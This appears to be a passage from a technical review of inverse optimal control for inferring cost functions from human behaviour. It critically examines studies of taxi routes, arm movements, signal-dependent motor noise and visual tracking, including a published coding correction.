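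As in the thermostat study, the result concerns prediction under familiar conditions. The features don't include traffic or the time of day, so if the fitted model assigns left turns a large penalty, the drivers may dislike them or may have to wait longer to make them. Both explanations imply the same routes until the city changes its traffic lights. The test uses new trips, but some may be by drivers who are also in the training data, and trips by one driver are unlikely to be independent.

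A harder test would withhold the destination. The companion study *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination and, from the first part of a trip, the destination itself.

### Arm movements and walking

Researchers who study human movement often assume an objective, compute the optimal movement and compare it with recordings. According to Bečanović and colleagues, minimising energy reproduces human walking well, while minimising angular jerk or changes in torque works best for grasping. Inverse methods became attractive when researchers began to suspect that people combine several objectives, because the weight of each objective then has to be estimated from the data.

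Researchers have applied KKT methods to recordings of walking, jumping and arm movements. Bečanović and colleagues complain that these studies rarely put the recovered weights back into the forward problem to check whether they reproduce the movement, though they cite a 2018 study of arm movements by Panchea and colleagues as an exception. They also argue that researchers should stop using the KKT approach in its current form, because noise is inherent in human movement. Their evidence includes two of their own studies from 2022, one on how muscles share the load during walking and one on assessing a set of cost terms. They list tests of their own single-level method on human data as future work.

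Menner and colleagues carried out the missing check. Three people each held one end of a jointed wooden object, while a robot held the other end and moved it out of position. Once the robot stopped, the person had to bring two of the object's joints back to target angles. Each person did this 15 times.

The cost penalises distance from the target angles, with a weight matrix Q, and the speed of the arm joints, with a weight matrix R whose diagonal entries sum to 1. Menner and colleagues smoothed the recorded angles with a filter and then minimised the squared gradient of the Lagrangian, a violation-minimising method. They left out one trial at a time, fitted the weights to the other 14 and computed the optimal movement for the trial they had left out. The table gives the average error over four arm angles and four object angles:

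| Subject | Error without constraints | Error with constraints | Error with the other subjects' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96° | 0.78° | 3.23° and 2.39° |
| 2 | 3.26° | 2.45° | 3.99° and 3.59° |
| 3 | 1.87° | 1.56° | 2.22° and 1.91° |

Menner and colleagues conclude that the models predict well and capture individual differences. The evidence for individual differences is strong for Subject 1 but weak for Subject 3. Subject 2's model predicts Subject 3's movements with an average error only 0.35° larger than Subject 3's own model does, while the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8° to 0.9° across trials.

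The low errors are less impressive than they look, because the forward problem fixes all the angles at their recorded values at the start and end of a 1.2-second segment. The estimated objective determines only the path between them.

The entries of Q are of the order of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ for Subjects 1, 2 and 3. At 10⁻⁶, the penalty for distance from the target is negligible compared with the penalty for speed. Without constraints, moving every arm joint at a constant speed then minimizes the total penalty for getting from a fixed start to a fixed end in a fixed time. Subject 3's unconstrained error of 1.87° is therefore roughly the error of a straight line between the recorded end points, which can be drawn without learning any weights.

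Without a fixed end point, these weights seem to predict much slower movements than people actually made. Menner and colleagues assume that people minimise their cost over an infinite horizon. In a simplified version with a single joint, a tracking weight q and a speed weight r, the remaining distance to the target shrinks by 63% every √(r/q) seconds. With r = 0.25, a 63% reduction takes about 5 seconds for Subject 1 and 500 seconds for Subject 3, whereas the real movements lasted about two seconds in total. The calculation is rough because the real task involves several joints. One possible reason for the slow predictions is that the multiplier for the fixed end point already accounts for most of the movement, so the estimated target term is small.

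Bečanović and colleagues leave out inequality constraints because people rarely move at their physical limits, but Menner and colleagues reduced their errors by 17% to 25% by adding constraints. The constraints on shoulder angles had by far the largest multipliers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Menner and colleagues based the candidate constraints on the range of the recorded movements, so a constraint can be active without corresponding to a physical limit. The subjects may have found some shoulder positions uncomfortable, in which case the constraint would substitute for a discomfort term missing from the cost.

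The researchers also chose the segment of each movement to suit the model. They used the first 60%, because people made small corrections near the target and the movements there were small compared with the measurement noise. Predictions over longer segments had larger errors. This choice is reasonable for studying planned movement, but the results then provide little evidence about the corrections.

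Menner and colleagues compared versions of their own method and didn't apply a prediction-fitting method to the recordings. Menner and Zeilinger later compared the KKT approach with likelihood methods, but only in simulation. The manipulation study therefore shows that a violation-minimising method can reproduce short human movements with both ends fixed, but not how much better a consistent estimator would have done.

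Human movement also raises a problem that the better losses in these methods do not solve. Bečanović and colleagues note that the objective may change during a movement and from one repetition to the next. If it does, more demonstrations would make the estimate more precise without making it describe any single movement, as in the example of the two occupants.

### Noise in the senses and muscles

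In human movement, large muscle commands produce larger errors than small ones, and the uncertainty of a sensory signal grows with its size, a relationship known as Weber's law. People seem to account for these errors when they plan a movement. An analyst who ignores this will estimate the wrong cost function, even from perfect recordings.

Suppose a person reaches for a target one unit away and plans a movement of size x. The actual movement is x plus an error with a standard deviation of cx. The expected squared miss plus the cost of effort is

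(x − 1)² + c²x² + rx²,

which is lowest at x = 1/(1 + c² + r). The person aims slightly short, both to save effort and because a smaller movement is more accurate. An analyst who assumes that the size of the error doesn't depend on the movement expects x = 1/(1 + r), and so estimates the effort cost as r + c². If r is 0.05 and c is 0.2, the estimate is 0.09, almost twice the true value. More demonstrations don't help.

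The average movement alone can't separate r from c², but the scatter can, because its standard deviation is cx. A likelihood that includes the right noise model uses both. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, derive such a likelihood for linear systems with quadratic costs. It has to allow for the fact that people act on what they believe about their position, speed and surroundings, which the analyst can't observe. For each candidate set of costs, the method works as follows:

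1. It computes the best feedback rule and the best way for the person to update their beliefs from noisy sensations. With this kind of noise each depends on the other, so the method improves them in turn.
2. It keeps a probability distribution over what the person currently believes, given the movement so far.
3. It predicts the next state. Because the noise scales with the command, this prediction isn't normally distributed, so the method replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance.
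4. It calculates how probable the recorded next state was, and uses that state to update the distribution over the person's beliefs.

The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the costs. The analyst needs only the recorded trajectory, not the muscle commands or the sensations. The method can also handle recordings that contain only positions measured with random error.

Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated reaches with three unknown costs, for speed at the end, acceleration at the end and effort. The average error in the logarithms of the costs was 0.027, and it rose to 1.766 when they left out the signal-dependent noise. If these are natural logarithms, the costs were typically off by about 3% in the first case and a factor of almost 6 in the second.

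In a stronger comparison, the analyst replaces the signal-dependent noise with constant noise of the correct average size. The error was still 0.702, or about a factor of 2. This correction isn't enough for the same reason as in the reaching example. Constant noise adds the same amount to the expected miss whatever the person does, so it gives them no reason to make a smaller movement, and the analyst still mistakes their caution for a dislike of effort.

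Because the third step uses a normal approximation, the usual consistency argument for maximum likelihood doesn't strictly apply. Schultheis and colleagues found no sign of bias down to an error of about 0.03, but they acknowledge that the approximation may introduce systematic errors. They also treat the noise levels as known. In the reaching example, an analyst who assumes that c is 0.3 when it is really 0.2 will estimate an effort cost of zero. In principle, the analyst could estimate the noise levels from the same likelihood.

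Schultheis and colleagues applied their method to real reaching movements by a rhesus monkey, which had to move its hand from a central position to a target and hold it there for a reward. The recordings contained only positions. They found that movements simulated with the estimated costs looked convincingly like the real ones. They compared their method with simpler noise models on simulated data, where they knew the true costs, so the size of the improvement for real movements remains uncertain.

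Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, applied related models to people who tracked a moving target. Their study has the unusual advantage that psychologists can separately measure one of the model's unknowns, perceptual uncertainty, which is the random error in where a person sees the target. The standard measurement is a forced-choice task, in which the person compares two successive displays. If the tracking model is right and people see equally well in both tasks, the two estimates of perceptual uncertainty should agree.

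Straub and Rothkopf compared four models. One of them, a Kalman filter, treats the person's response as their best estimate of the target's position. Another, which they call the subjective actor, also allows for the cost of moving, motor error and mistaken beliefs about how the target moves. The original paper reported fairly close agreement for the subjective actor. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, then found that their code had multiplied the forced-choice estimates by √2 when it should have divided them, so all the ratios doubled:

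| Estimate from tracking divided by estimate from forced choice | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective actor, five higher contrasts | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| Kalman filter, five higher contrasts | 1.73 | 3.46 |
| Subjective actor, lowest contrast | 2.20 | 4.40 |
| Kalman filter, lowest contrast | 2.93 | 5.87 |

Straub and Rothkopf say that the correction doesn't qualitatively change their conclusions. The subjective actor is still closer to the forced-choice measurements than the Kalman filter is. This makes sense because a person may follow a target slowly either because they can't see it well or because moving quickly takes effort. A model that leaves out this effort attributes all the delay to poor vision.

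The correction weakens the case that the model measures perception accurately. Even at the higher contrasts, the uncertainty inferred from tracking is now more than twice as large as the forced-choice estimate, and its variance is nearly six times as large. People may see less well while tracking, perhaps because they also have to control their hand. The model may also be attributing some other source of error to vision, in which case its estimates of the costs could be wrong too. Held-out predictions of the tracking data might not reveal such a mistake, because poor vision and a reluctance to move could explain the delay equally well.

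These distinctions matter when researchers use the estimates to compare people. *Study protocol TransTAM* (2024) describes a planned clinical study of emotional disorders that will use the tracking model to estimate motor variability, internal costs and beliefs. It cites earlier findings that anxious people move with less variability and that effort feels more costly to people with major depression. Suppose anxiety reduces c in the reaching example from 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves the true effort cost at 0.05. An analyst who assumes constant noise would estimate an effort cost of 0.09 for the calm group and 0.06 for the anxious group. The analyst would then report a difference in motivation, although the groups differ only in how precisely they move.
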